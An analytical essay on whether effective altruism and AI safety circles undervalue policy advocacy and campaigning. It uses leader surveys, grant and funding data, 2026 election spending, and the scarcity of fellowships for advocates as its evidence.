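The more likely explanation is that most of these organisations did research, made grants or recruited members, and none of those that 80,000 Hours named existed mainly to lobby on AI. The head of a research institute can think governments badly need people who understand AI and still have no job for a former congressional staffer. 80,000 Hours could not tell whether respondents wanted the experts to work in government, at outside organisations or at new policy groups. When readers of 80,000 Hours' *Survey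 of EA org leaders* (2018) asked whether the second question covered only jobs inside the movement, 80,000 Hours replied that it meant the best jobs anywhere in the world.

Far fewer respondents wanted more campaigners. In 2018 only eight people thought the movement needed more movement builders, speakers and campaign leaders, down from 14 the year before. In a group this small, a change of six may only mean that different people came to Oakland. The category also combines very different jobs, such as giving talks to recruit effective altruists and organising calls to Congress. The 2018 respondents thought the movement's main problem was turning moderately involved people into dedicated ones, and cared less about reaching new people. That would reduce their demand for public speakers whatever they thought of campaigns for AI laws. Neither year's list included lobbyists, so respondents could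 not ask for more of them.

### Need and status

Leaders can need more people with a skill without respecting it highly, or respect it without needing more of them, and the same two surveys include good examples of both. Philosophers ranked last in need both times, which 80,000 Hours put down to a glut of philosophy graduates. Yet when it asked the 2018 group how they had first come across the movement's ideas, it was surprised by how many named philosophers, most often Peter Singer. Few movements have probably thought more highly of philosophers, but the leaders already had enough of them.

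Operations, the work of running an organisation, such as hiring, budgets and offices, is the opposite case. In 2017, 80,000 Hours called it vital but "a little unglamorous", and thought the jobs were especially valuable to take because people underappreciated the work. A year later, twice as many leaders wanted operations staff for their own organisation. So a role can be in demand partly because it has low status and too few people choose it.

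Leaders may have named policy experts because they admired them, or because members preferred more admired careers and left government jobs unfilled. Elmore's complaint is therefore compatible with policy experts getting 23 mentions out of 37. Similarly, the eight mentions for campaign leaders don't establish that anyone looked down on them. 80,000 Hours suspected that most of the low scores reflected a glut, but that seems unlikely for campaign leaders.

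Status within the movement can also change quickly. A commenter on the 2018 results, who was hiring for Rethink Priorities, wrote that earning to give (taking a well-paid job to donate) had once been high-status but had become "depressing and low-status". The commenter thought 80,000 Hours' messages had discouraged people from a good option. 80,000 Hours replied that it still considered earning to give a great option for many people and hadn't meant to demoralise anyone. If 80,000 Hours can unintentionally lower a career's status, its years of calling policy experts the movement's greatest need should have raised theirs, but it gave campaigners no similar endorsement.

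### What a government staffer was worth

In the 2018 survey, 80,000 Hours also asked how much Open Philanthropy should be willing to pay to immediately add someone to the community who could get a particular kind of job or had a particular background. Eighteen leaders answered.

| Person added to the community | Mean | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI strategy researcher at OpenAI, DeepMind or Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute | $3.95 million | $1.43 million | $10 million |
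| Senior security staffer in the US government, working on AI | $11.83 million | $2.5 million | $21.5 million |
| Technical AI safety researcher | $3.29 million | $2.5 million | $8.2 million |
| Policy researcher on catastrophic biological risks | $1.6 million | $0.95 million | $3.8 million |
| China specialist starting a master's degree in public policy | $2.13 million | $1 million | $5.9 million |

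The $11.83 million is in the second of five rows in 80,000 Hours' table, and that row has no label. It almost certainly belongs to the staffer, who is the second of the five people in the question, because the labels on the other four rows match the other four people in order.

Leaders' mean valuation of a government staffer was 3.6 times that of a safety researcher, but the medians were equal, so the middle of the group valued the two about equally. A few very large answers raised the mean for the staffer. The 18 answers add up to about $213 million, of which the nine lowest can account for at most $22.5 million. The rest came from the other nine people, or a few of them.

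Even so, these leaders did not on the whole rank the staffer below the scientist. They also put the typical value of both well above that of the strategy researcher, the closest of the five to the governance researchers whom Green-Lowe thinks the field has in excess. 80,000 Hours warned that the answers were hard to interpret, because some respondents may have pictured Open Philanthropy giving up good grants that same year and others its least useful spending decades later. The price also depends on how few people can get such a job. And the staffer does policy work inside the government, while respondents were not asked to price a lobbyist working from outside.

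### The forums of 2019 and 2024

In July 2019 the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours sent a similar survey to 56 people invited to that year's forum, and 33 replied. Demand for policy experts stayed high. According to an analysis by Rethink Charity, which then ran the annual survey of members, government and policy expertise drew 12.9 per cent of all mentions for the movement as a whole, the most of any skill. Its share in 2018 was almost exactly the same, at 23 of 178 mentions. Technical AI expertise drew about 7 per cent. Demand for movement building partly recovered, although the 2019 survey described it as public speakers and "faces" of the movement, which is even further from lobbying.

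One answer from 2019 is closer to Elmore's complaint than any of the totals. Asked for the movement's most pressing problem, one leader out of 33 respondents said that members were too cautious about what they worked on and wanted jobs the community already approved of, such as those at its own organisations. The leader's example of what members neglected was learning about a specific area of government. This answer implies that seeking approval steers careers away from policy, but it blames members' caution and does not mention contempt for anyone.

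Some members complained about who had been asked. Three staff of the Centre for Effective Altruism had chosen the guests by voting on a list, and the charity's interim director later accepted that calling them the movement's leaders was probably a mistake. Six of the 33 respondents worked for Open Philanthropy, more than for any other organisation. This is a serious weakness in a survey of what effective altruists think, but it matters less for Elmore's narrower claim about an influential core, because a guest list drawn up by insiders is a reasonable sample of that core. *New data suggests the leaders priorities represent the core* compared the 2019 answers with about 2,500 responses to the members' survey and found that the leaders' cause priorities matched those of the more engaged half quite well.

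Rethink Priorities (2024) asked 25 attendees of the 2024 forum a better question. They rated each skill from 1 to 7 for how valuable it would be to recruit across the movement over five years, so they didn't have to leave one skill out to include another. Leadership and strategy had the highest average rating, at 6.8, while philosophical training averaged 3.0. Government and policy expertise was among the highest-rated skills, and respondents agreed about it more than about most others. Media and public engagement skills also scored well, while various technical skills scored lower.

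The attendees also rated the value of outreach to different audiences, with excellent outreach to undergraduates at the top 20 universities set at 1. The median rating was 5 for current policymakers and 5.5 for sympathetic journalists, compared with 1.5 to 2 for groups of students and academics. Only outreach to very rich people scored higher, at 7.5. These ratings are much better evidence of how attendees valued advocacy than any count of policy experts, because advocates mostly talk to policymakers and the press. Attendees thought this work was several times as valuable as the campus recruiting that the movement is known for.

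The respondents weren't a neutral panel, though, because the organisers had chosen attendees with the movement's public image and funding in mind and had invited some because they worked in communications or fundraising. They had half an hour for the survey, and two said afterwards that they had felt rushed. Their answers also changed when they were asked about recruits. Asked whose career would do the most good, given equal commitment, they gave the highest median ratings to professors at top universities who shared the movement's aims and to doctoral students in machine learning, each at three times the rating of the typical attendee of the movement's conferences. Perhaps they valued influence over officials as an outcome but still pictured the ideal member as an academic. The differences between recruits were small, however, and many respondents found these questions difficult.

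### What members say

The annual EA Survey reaches far more people, but its main questions on priorities are about causes such as global poverty and AI risk (*EA Survey 2019 Series*, 2019). A member who calls AI risk the top priority may want to fund laboratories, lobbyists or both, so the answers don't show how much members value policy work. The survey also has no reliable way to sample the movement, and *EA Survey 2019 Series* reports that it over-represents people who subscribe to the movement's own media.

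Its questions about careers are more useful. In 2019, 1,206 members listed the areas in which they had at least three years of work or graduate study. Software engineering was the most common, at 27.2 per cent, while 9.8 per cent had experience in government and policy. This gives some support to the leaders' view that policy people were scarce. Members didn't seem to be avoiding the field. Among those who planned to work at an effective altruist organisation, the most common other plan was "Think tanks / lobbying / advocacy", which 242 people chose. This option combines think-tank research with lobbying, so we can't tell from it whether members prefer one to the other.

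Another result from that year fits the leaders' lack of interest in hiring policy experts for their own organisations. People who hoped to work at effective altruist organisations but never had seemed more likely to have government or policy experience than people who had worked at one. Rethink Charity's analysts suggested there might be an oversupply of such candidates. Yet leaders that year named policy expertise as the movement's greatest need. An experienced civil servant who read that and was then repeatedly rejected might well feel undervalued, even if the employers respected her but had no policy job to offer.

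AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* comes closest to measuring status. In 2024 the company surveyed about 250 effective altruists who worked on causes other than technical AI safety, and about 125 grant-funded researchers in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It recruited them through posts on the EA Forum and a similar site, and gave $40 to charity for each respondent. Respondents gave their opinion on a series of statements, then predicted how their community as a whole would answer.

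The effective altruists surveyed overestimated how much other members valued learning to do research and write code, and underestimated how much they valued communicating ideas and being good with people. They overestimated the value others placed on high intelligence by a factor of about 2.5. If this is right, members believe their community ranks clever technical people highest, but most of them don't privately endorse that ranking. Campaigners who feel looked down on may share this mistaken impression.

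Even a mistaken impression could do harm, because a student who thinks everyone admires programmers has a reason to become one. Members' predictions may also reflect the community's real standards better than their stated opinions do. People like to say that they value hard work and kindness, and might reveal those standards only when describing somebody else. The survey can't distinguish these explanations. Members similarly overestimated how highly others rated AI risk, and AE Studio noted that their predictions matched the pattern of funding better than their own opinions did. So members may partly be mistaking the largest funder's views for the movement's.

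Some of the alignment researchers complained of the opposite bias, writing that unclear standards for who counts as an alignment researcher might lead the field to reward good communication over real progress in research. "Communication" here probably means explaining one's research well, so the comments are weak evidence that campaigners benefit. But not all researchers feel that their work is valued most.

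### Researchers who support a pause

More than 60 per cent of the alignment researchers agreed that they currently supported "pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". So PauseAI's central aim, or something near it, had majority support among the technical researchers who, according to Elmore, have the highest status. The share was larger than among Forum users, but the question was also looser, since someone who wants companies to take twice as long over each new model could agree with it.

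The statement didn't mention governments. The best predictor of a researcher's answer was how much weight they gave to individual liberty in a questionnaire about moral values, and AE Studio wondered how the same people would react to a government-enforced pause. Some of the 60 per cent may have been hoping that companies would slow down voluntarily, and might not sympathise with a campaign to force them to.

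Still, opposition to a slowdown can't explain why most of these researchers stayed away from Elmore's protests. Besides the snobbery she suspects and the tactical doubts Shulman raised, a cautious temperament may have kept some of them away, even if they admired the protesters. Fewer than 15 per cent of either group scored as strong risk-takers on AE Studio's personality questions.

### AI safety leaders in 2026

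The strongest and most recent survey evidence that insiders value advocacy comes from February 2026. Fifty-nine people due to attend a small summit on existential risk, run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, answered questions about the field and agreed to have their answers published. Of these, 58 chose up to three areas of work, out of 14, that they thought most needed significantly more resources. The top four were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy (pressing companies to change), and US-China relations. Technical AI safety research came tenth, chosen by 15 per cent.

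This result differs sharply from the eight votes for campaign leaders in 2018. The two questions differ too much to measure a trend, but the Oakland group seems unlikely to have put advocacy first. The result supports Green-Lowe's claim that advocates get too few resources much more directly than it contradicts Elmore's claim about respect, because respondents were choosing where extra effort should go, and technical research already had plenty. In memos for the same event, attendees broadly agreed that the field was short of talent rather than money, which fits the lack of training places for advocates.

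It is also unclear which policies the extra advocates would push for. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more effort on the risk that people would use AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, respondents wanted slightly less effort on the risk that AI systems themselves would take over, the one PauseAI US talks about most. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on AI takeover, while those who expected AGI later leaned clearly towards less. The list of dangers had no option for a pause, but one respondent asked for a separate category for a slowdown or moratorium and would have given it "much more".

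Critics objected to the guest list, as they had in 2019. One researcher said the organisers had selected people who already shared a particular outlook, which he thought represented perhaps 30 per cent of thinking about existential risk. He added that the organisers had given attendees memos arguing for more work on AI-assisted seizures of power, then polled them on that subject. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered the poll before reading anything. Another commenter listed the people around PauseAI as one of five groups outside the summit's main circle, and named Elmore as the sort of critic whose presence would show that the organisers wanted real disagreement. An attendee estimated that about half of the five groups were decently represented, but didn't say which.

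The way the guests were selected makes the survey a poor guide to opinion across AI safety. But the selection was probably biased against the protesters, and the guests still put advocacy first.

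## Where the money has gone

The field had just had its best-funded year when some guests at the February 2026 summit put advocacy first. Nobody has published a full account of how that year's money was divided among technical research, governance research, policy work and advocacy. Funders publish lists of grants, which a few people have tried to add up. The lists show that advocates get much less than researchers, but they are too rough to show how much less.

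### Totals for 2025

*AI safety funder bulletin* lists figures that add up to roughly $550 million for 2025. Coefficient Giving accounts for $400 million of that, the sum of public grants from two of its funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks more broadly. The compiler warns that some money may be counted twice, as when one funder gives through another. The bulletin also does not sort grants by kind of work, so it doesn't show how much went to advocacy. An older overview on the Forum is even less useful for this question because its writer counted only research as AI safety, which excluded lobbying groups.

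In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger wrote that the funder's giving to technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. He wrote that better AI systems had made safety experiments more practical, so the main constraints were now money and talent. Early in 2025, his team had invited research proposals and expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, according to Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*. Berger gave no matching figure for governance, policy work or advocacy.

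Subtracting $157 million from $400 million doesn't show how much went to those other kinds of work, because the two figures come from different counts. The bulletin's compiler found 226 public grants from Coefficient Giving for all of its AI safety work, which leaves fewer than 26 for everything else if the technical team made more than 200. A Forum member who looked only at the AI fund's page found 158, fewer than the technical team alone says it made. The public lists must be missing many grants, so any percentage calculated from them is doubtful.

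Some of the smaller funders have clearer preferences. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, mostly supports academic research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, backed by Jaan Tallinn, gave $35 million in 89 grants. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists speed limits on AI, liability laws, certification for data centres and off-switches among Tallinn's priorities. No other funder on the list has stated aims so close to the campaigners' own, though a donor with these aims might still fund research rather than campaigns.

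Research can also draw on public money. The British government's AI Security Institute runs a programme that has raised £27 million for alignment research and announced its first 60 awards. Governments rarely pay people to lobby them, so advocates have fewer sources of funding. A donor comparing how neglected the two kinds of work are would need to count public money too.

### The larger grants

Individual grants are easier to check than totals. The table lists some that Coefficient Giving made in 2025, most of them before it changed its name from Open Philanthropy.

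| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | $36.6 million | Technical research |
| FAR.AI | $28.7 million | Mostly technical research |
| BlueDot Impact | $25.6 million | Training people for AI safety work |
| MATS | $23.6 million | Training researchers |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $11.5 million | Governance research |
| RAND | $10.0 million | Testing AI systems to inform policy |
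| Oxford AI Governance Initiative | $5.4 million | Governance research |
| GovAI | $3.0 million | Governance research |
| Global Shield | $2.3 million | Advocacy on global catastrophic risks |
| Palisade Research | $2.1 million | Research on dangerous AI capabilities |

The Redwood and BlueDot amounts come from a 2026 Forum post. The funder, Open Philanthropy, lists the Oxford, GovAI and Global Shield amounts in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. The others come from Longterm Wiki, a site that copies the funder's grant descriptions.

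Redwood and FAR.AI together received about $65 million, and the three governance research groups received about $20 million. Global Shield received $2.3 million, and its grant is the only one with "advocacy" in the title. One side or the other in the debate chose to mention these grants, so the ratios don't hold for the whole budget. But reversing the order would take a lot of unlisted advocacy grants.

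The amounts also cover different periods, which people who quote them often leave out. FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies how AI systems fail, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that five principal supporters had committed that much during 2025. Most of it must be the Coefficient Giving grant, which runs for three years, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*, and so provides about $9.6 million a year. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has two years to spend its money, according to Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*, or about $5.8 million a year. The annual gap between the two is therefore narrower than the totals suggest.

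The Forum post puts funding for MATS, which mentors new safety researchers, at nearly $40 million. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support* lists a grant of $23.6 million over two years, but the site marks that entry as having failed a source check. MATS may have received other grants in the same year, but without evidence of them the higher figure is unreliable.

The grants are even harder to sort by kind of work. The RAND grant pays for methods of testing AI systems for dangerous abilities, which sounds technical, but a member of the funder's governance team recommended it, according to Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*. FAR.AI's grant includes money for a governance team. The funder filed the MATS grant under a separate heading for building up the field, although many of the people MATS trains become technical researchers. A Forum commenter counts Palisade as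 an advocacy group, while Longterm Wiki's *Palisade Research — General Support (2025)* describes a group that studies hacking, deception and persuasion by AI. Palisade could reasonably be either, since the same demonstration of an AI system misbehaving can inform scientists and persuade senators.

### Research charities or lobbying groups

In the 2026 Forum post, a writer at Stanford used the Redwood, FAR.AI, BlueDot and MATS grants to argue that research charities have plenty of money and lobbying groups have very little. The writer recommended that donors give to 501(c)(4) groups instead of 501(c)(3) charities, even though they would lose the tax deduction. Like Green-Lowe, the writer doubted that companies would voluntarily adopt safety measures that slow them down.

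A donor who gives to a lobbying group instead of a research charity loses the tax deduction. Suppose a donor with an income of $5 million gives $1 million to a research charity. Under the rules in force since 2026, gifts up to 0.5 per cent of income, here $25,000, earn no deduction. The other $975,000 saves tax at 35 per cent, or $341,250, so the gift costs the donor $658,750. The donor could give that amount to a lobbying group at the same personal cost, so lobbying is the better choice only if each dollar does more than about 1.5 times as much good as a dollar of research. A donor with an income of $3 million who gives $15,000 would get no deduction either way, because the whole gift falls within the 0.5 per cent, so lobbying only has to be slightly better.

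That is not a demanding test if the writer is right about how scarce lobbying money is. But the calculation doesn't apply to gifts of shares. The writer expects much of the new money in AI safety to come from Anthropic's stock market listing, so many of the donors the post is meant to persuade will be holding shares.

As evidence of scarcity, the writer says that the largest AI safety 501(c)(4), the action fund of the Center for AI Safety, spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025, while eleven large technology companies spent over $105 million. The second figure is too high for this comparison because it covers all of those companies' federal lobbying, much of which is not about AI. The gap is still large, though. OpenAI alone spent $2.99 million, up from $260,000 in 2023 and nearly ten times what the action fund spent.

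It is less clear that a gap means the next dollar would do a lot of good. The writer's best example of effective lobbying is Nvidia's opposition to a measure that would have made chipmakers fill American orders before selling to certain countries. The Senate passed it as part of a defence bill, but it was dropped in negotiations with the House after Nvidia, which spent $4.95 million on lobbying that year, opposed it. Safety groups, however, mostly want to pass laws rather than stop them, which takes a majority in both chambers and usually 60 votes in the Senate. A small sum that is enough to block a bill may be far too little to pass one.

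The post's weakest claim was that only three of the 158 grants on Coefficient Giving's page were for policy work. The writer had searched for the word "policy", and admitted that this was "not the most robust methodology" after a reader named five more grants of over $1 million each, including grants to Oxford, GovAI and Global Shield. The writer replied that all five still seemed to have gone to 501(c)(3) charities, and asked readers to name any large gift to a 501(c)(4). The writer had found only one, $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation in August 2024, and nobody in the discussion added another. Even with the correction, Coefficient Giving pays for a good deal of governance research and very little lobbying.

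The reason for this matters for the complaint about respect. According to the post, the cause is the structure of giving. Private foundations have to supervise grants to 501(c)(4) groups closely, and most donor-advised funds and company matching schemes cannot give these groups significant support. Coefficient Giving is free to support them, but the writer thinks it worries about its reputation.

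Another member, who has written several times about where to give, thought the tax categories were irrelevant. MIRI, Palisade and PauseAI US are all 501(c)(3) charities that do advocacy, and the commenter said that all of them except perhaps MIRI were also short of money. If tax rules were the main obstacle, charities that stay within them should have no more trouble raising money than a research institute. The commenter concluded that large funders, with a couple of exceptions such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, don't like advocacy about extinction. That explains PauseAI US's difficulties better than the tax code does, though it doesn't explain why the funders dislike such advocacy. It fits Palisade less well, since Palisade received $2.1 million from the largest of these funders.

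The same commenter admitted that lobbying is hard to judge from outside, and preferred ControlAI because it publishes a lot about what it does. ControlAI had briefed more than 250 lawmakers in four countries. It was accepting only gifts of $100,000 or more, which ruled out most of the individual donors the post was written for.

### Money for the 2026 elections

Some advisers to donors would fund election campaigns as well as lobbying. The Forum writer passed on an estimate, without vouching for it, that gifts to politicians and political committees do about five times as much good as gifts to the best 501(c)(4) groups. Charities may not take part in elections, so this money can't appear in the grant lists. It comes mostly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but must disclose their donors.

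The main network on the safety side is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group with three allied super PACs, one Democratic, one Republican and one bipartisan. Its main opponent is Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules in place of state laws. Leading the Future's backers include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Both sides depend on money from the AI industry. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers and a few rich individuals had given over $180 million to such groups, counting both sides together, before the November vote.

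| | Groups wanting stronger safeguards | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Primaries, filings to 20 October | $32.1 million | About $26 million |
| General elections, filings to 20 October | $6.9 million | About $8 million |
| Whole campaign, count after the vote | More than $63 million (Public First alone) | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 10 of 17 (Public First alone) | 41 of 48 |

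The first two rows are CNBC's totals from federal filings, as reported in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. The other rows come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which got the $63 million figure from Public First itself. The win rates are weak evidence of whose money worked better, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats and two of its races were still undecided.

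It is hard to find out who paid for the safety side's campaign. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 but forbade the group to spend it on elections, as Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed. Most newspapers had assumed the money would go into the elections. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July on the same terms, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026). By some point that summer or autumn the group had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, if the figure in Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* is right. That leaves about $40 million that could go into campaigns, which is close to the $39 million in the filings. If Public First's total of $63 million is all election spending, other donors must have given over $20 million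 more. Otherwise the total includes general publicity about AI, which Anthropic's gifts could pay for.

Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reported that six people had given directly to the super PACs by April, and linked them to effective altruism and AI safety in the Bay Area. The largest gift was $500,000 from Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley. At least another $5.5 million had come from anonymous donors through Public First Action. Amodei then gave $1 million of his own money, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*. Anthropic employees gave $2.15 million in a single quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*. The named gifts with known amounts total less than $4 million, so most of the money can't be traced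 to effective altruists or to anyone else.

Even so, the sums are large compared with what Green-Lowe or Elmore had to work with. Public First's side spent about $15 million on one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. At the rate it was spending in its last months, the Center for AI Policy would have taken more than nine years to spend that much. Bores lost, 39 per cent to 35, although the other side spent only about $8 million against him.

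The connection with effective altruism probably did him some harm. People associated with the movement had donated to him, and Leading the Future claimed in an advertisement that groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, were backing him. Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* called the claim inaccurate. A funder worried about its reputation could take this as a reason to stay out of politics. But the race also hurt Leading the Future, because Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested.

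This election spending doesn't prove that advocates are no longer short of money. Campaign advertising pays consultants and television stations, and leaves behind few people who know congressional staff. Elections also come every two years, while a lobbying group has to pay its staff every month. The spending does show that a good number of people who worry about AI are willing to fund politics when they don't need a grantmaker's approval.

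### One dominant funder

Advocacy groups still depend on grantmakers for most of their annual income. If one grantmaker holds three-quarters of the money, its rejection hurts a group more than an ordinary one would. Coefficient Giving's average public grant for AI safety in 2025 was about $1.8 million, a little more than the Center for AI Policy spent in a year. The average from the Survival and Flourishing Fund was about $390,000, and from Manifund about $26,000. Without a Coefficient Giving grant, a group of the Center's size would need about four average grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, or about sixty from Manifund, to cover a year's spending. The averages include some very large grants, but they explain why a group can have several supportive small donors and still close.

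A large funder also affects what smaller ones do. Suppose five funders each have a 30 per cent chance of approving an unusual but decent group. If they judge independently, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one approves it. If the other four follow the largest, the chance is 30 per cent. Nobody has measured how closely the AI safety funders follow one another, but one survey asked a related question.

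In August 2023, 41 of the 45 people invited to a meeting about the future of effective altruism filled in a questionnaire. Most ran or helped to run organisations that support the movement in general. They rated how far their own organisation's priorities ended up deferring to other organisations, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (totally). The average was 4.4 for deference to Open Philanthropy and 2.1 for deference to the Centre for Effective Altruism.

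So Open Philanthropy had far more influence over these organisations than the body that looks most like the movement's headquarters. But an average of 4.4 is only a little above the middle of the scale, and with a standard deviation of 1.6, some respondents must have thought their organisation deferred very little. The invitation list also included Berger and Lewis Bollard, who worked for Open Philanthropy, and it isn't clear what they would have meant by deferring to it.

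A larger weakness is that the question doesn't distinguish between organisations that defer because they trust a funder's research and those that defer because they need its money. Elmore's account of trying to please Open Philanthropy at Rethink Priorities is about money. Deferring out of trust is less worrying, but it has the same effect on a group that Open Philanthropy has turned down for a bad reason, because the mistake still spreads. None of the questions was about advocacy, so the survey shows how a funder's doubts about campaigners could spread, but not that they did.

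Coefficient Giving's dominance may be shrinking. *AI safety funder bulletin* puts its giving at $1 billion of an expected total of about $1.8 billion in 2026, a little over half. In March, Berger wrote more cautiously that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because his staff might put their time into starting organisations that could grow later. The bulletin's figure for Longview Philanthropy, $350 million, is the compiler's estimate, made by doubling the rise in the total on Longview's website between the end of 2025 and June.

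New donors will not necessarily be more willing to fund campaigners. The next largest newcomer on the list is the OpenAI Foundation, with an estimated $250 million. It plans to work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and their effects on young people. Because it owns a large stake in OpenAI, it would probably not fund lobbying for rules that the company opposed. Berger also warned that working with more donors creates a temptation to avoid risk, though he wants Coefficient Giving to resist it. In 2025, Coefficient Giving moved over $200 million for donors other than Good Ventures.

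### Campaigns for hens, housing and AI

Coefficient Giving is not averse to advocacy in general, since it funds campaigns in other areas. It counts improving the lives of more than 3 billion farm animals among its main achievements, and attributes most of this to commitments from companies. Campaigners won many of these commitments by publicly pressuring food companies, which is an outsider strategy. The grants can be substantial, such as the $1,726,120 Open Philanthropy listed in general support for Çiftlik Hayvanlarını Koruma Derneği, a Turkish group that campaigns for cage-free eggs. Coefficient Giving's staff project that the reforms will improve another 10 billion lives over the next ten years if companies and governments keep to them. Both estimates of animals helped are the funder's own, and companies can break their commitments.

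In global health, the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity with roots in effective altruism, persuades governments to set and enforce limits on lead in paint. It works directly with officials, and hardly anyone opposes these limits, so its example is a poor guide to how a funder would treat a campaign against rich opponents.

Housing is a better comparison. Berger, who ran Open Philanthropy's American policy work in its early years, recalls that many academics already believed zoning rules made housing expensive, but almost no organisers were pressing politicians about it. His small grants to two California groups and a conference were enough to make Open Philanthropy the largest funder of the movement to build more homes. Later grants included $450,000 for housing advocacy in Washington state. Berger credits the movement with leading the campaigns for a large rezoning in New York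 and for SB 79, a California law that he expects to allow hundreds of thousands of new homes.

This is almost exactly Green-Lowe's argument about carpenters and surveyors. The housing research existed, nobody was taking it to legislators, and a little money for organisers achieved a lot. Housing campaigns also have determined opponents, and the laws they produce can have bad side effects. So the same funder has accepted about housing most of what Green-Lowe wanted it to accept about AI.

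It has also taken chances on inexperienced people. When it hired Bollard to lead its farm animal work in 2015, he was a couple of years out of law school, and the organisation said publicly that it worried he might not have enough experience. Berger now presents him as a model for other staff. Inexperience was also one of the main criticisms of the Center for AI Policy. But a funder can supervise an inexperienced employee much more closely than an outside group, and an unconvincing campaign about eggs is unlikely to lock in a bad law for decades, as poor advocacy on AI could.

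The caution is therefore mostly specific to AI, and there are two possible reasons for it. One is the uncertainty Muehlhauser described. A funder that wants fewer caged hens knows that a cage-free pledge helps and can count the pledges, and housing advocates started with an academic consensus behind them. In AI, a funder may not know whether a given law would help. Berger's history fits this explanation. He says the field at first lacked both talent and strategic clarity, which is why the early money went to training and research centres.

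The other reason is closeness to the companies. Carlsmith went from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, whereas people who fund animal charities would be unlikely to leave for an egg producer. Berger writes that some of the people he tries to recruit think safety work at a large AI company would be about as useful as making grants, and he is considering higher pay to compete. These are signs that funders and AI companies share a labour market, which is what Elmore complains about, but they are compatible with honest grantmaking.

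Anthropic's gifts complicate her theory. It gave $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for safety standards and whistleblower protections. That is more than all the governance and policy grants in the table combined, including the one for Global Shield. A funder that wanted to please Anthropic would have had little reason to refuse a group that asked for audits, since Amodei has called for mandatory independent testing. It would have had more reason to refuse PauseAI US, which wants Anthropic to stop. Elmore could also point out that the refusals came in 2023 and 2025, before Anthropic had spent this much to support regulation.

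Spending on technical research more than tripled in a year once the funder decided that a lack of money was holding the work back. Advocacy has seen no comparable increase, but in the summer of 2026 Coefficient Giving was advertising AI policy jobs in Washington. If advocacy grants were scarce because too few staff understood politics, those hires should lead to more such grants within a year or two, including to groups that the AI companies dislike. If they lead only to more grants to think tanks, Elmore's explanation will look much stronger.

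## Whether attitudes affect recruitment and careers

Funders largely decide how many advocacy jobs exist, but a newcomer has to pass several stages before applying for one. Most begin with an introductory course, such as BlueDot Impact's. Those who want to do research can then take a technical bootcamp, a part-time project with a mentor and a full-time fellowship such as MATS, which often leads to a first research job. Each stage gives them work or experience they can cite when applying for the next. People who want to lobby, campaign or manage an organisation have no comparable route.

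Chris Clay, a maths student at Bristol, had won a place on Non-Trivial, a selective fellowship for people who have not yet started university, and expected the next step to be fairly easy. He then spent six months applying to fellowships without success. In 2025 he spent about 30 hours studying how the field trains people and posted his findings on the EA Forum. He counted more than 20 full-time fellowships but knew of only three for people who didn't want to be researchers, and none of the three admitted more than 2 per cent of its applicants.

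Clay included governance in AI safety, so his "researchers" are people who write about AI law as well as people who run experiments on AI systems. That makes his complaint similar to Green-Lowe's, although he is as worried about managers and founders as about advocates. As a rejected applicant, Clay has an obvious reason to blame the system, but most of the people he consulted agreed with him, and he says they were quicker to ask what he proposed to do about the problem than to ask whether it existed.

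### How research becomes the default

Clay thinks the fellowships do harm in three ways. One is that they select for research skill. Many people who now do policy work, advocacy or management first got in as researchers, so they may be using only their second-best skill. He guesses that someone who just misses a research fellowship, at the 94th percentile for research, could easily be at the 99th for government or advocacy work. If the two skills were unrelated, a filter that kept only the top 5 per cent of researchers would exclude 95 per cent of the best potential advocates. The loss would be smaller if good researchers also tended to be good advocates, and larger if, as Green-Lowe believes, people who choose a life of reading are less likely to enjoy persuading strangers.

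That estimate applies only to people who have to come in through a fellowship. Green-Lowe was a lawyer and did not. But Elmore left a research job to campaign, so at least one of the field's best-known advocates fits the pattern. Clay says his confidence in this part of the argument is medium to low.

His second point is that fellowships have become the accepted sign of success. Thousands of people apply to them every year, while very few write to organisations to propose some other kind of work. Some of the movement's advice has encouraged this. An older Forum post, *Even more early career EAs should try AI safety technical*, told newcomers to test themselves first on the work where they might do the most good, which it said was technical research. It granted that policy work could do a great deal of good, but argued that this depended on technical researchers solving the problem at some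 point. This argument is about impact and shows no contempt for policy, but a student who follows it will try policy only after failing at research, and will probably think of it as the lesser option.

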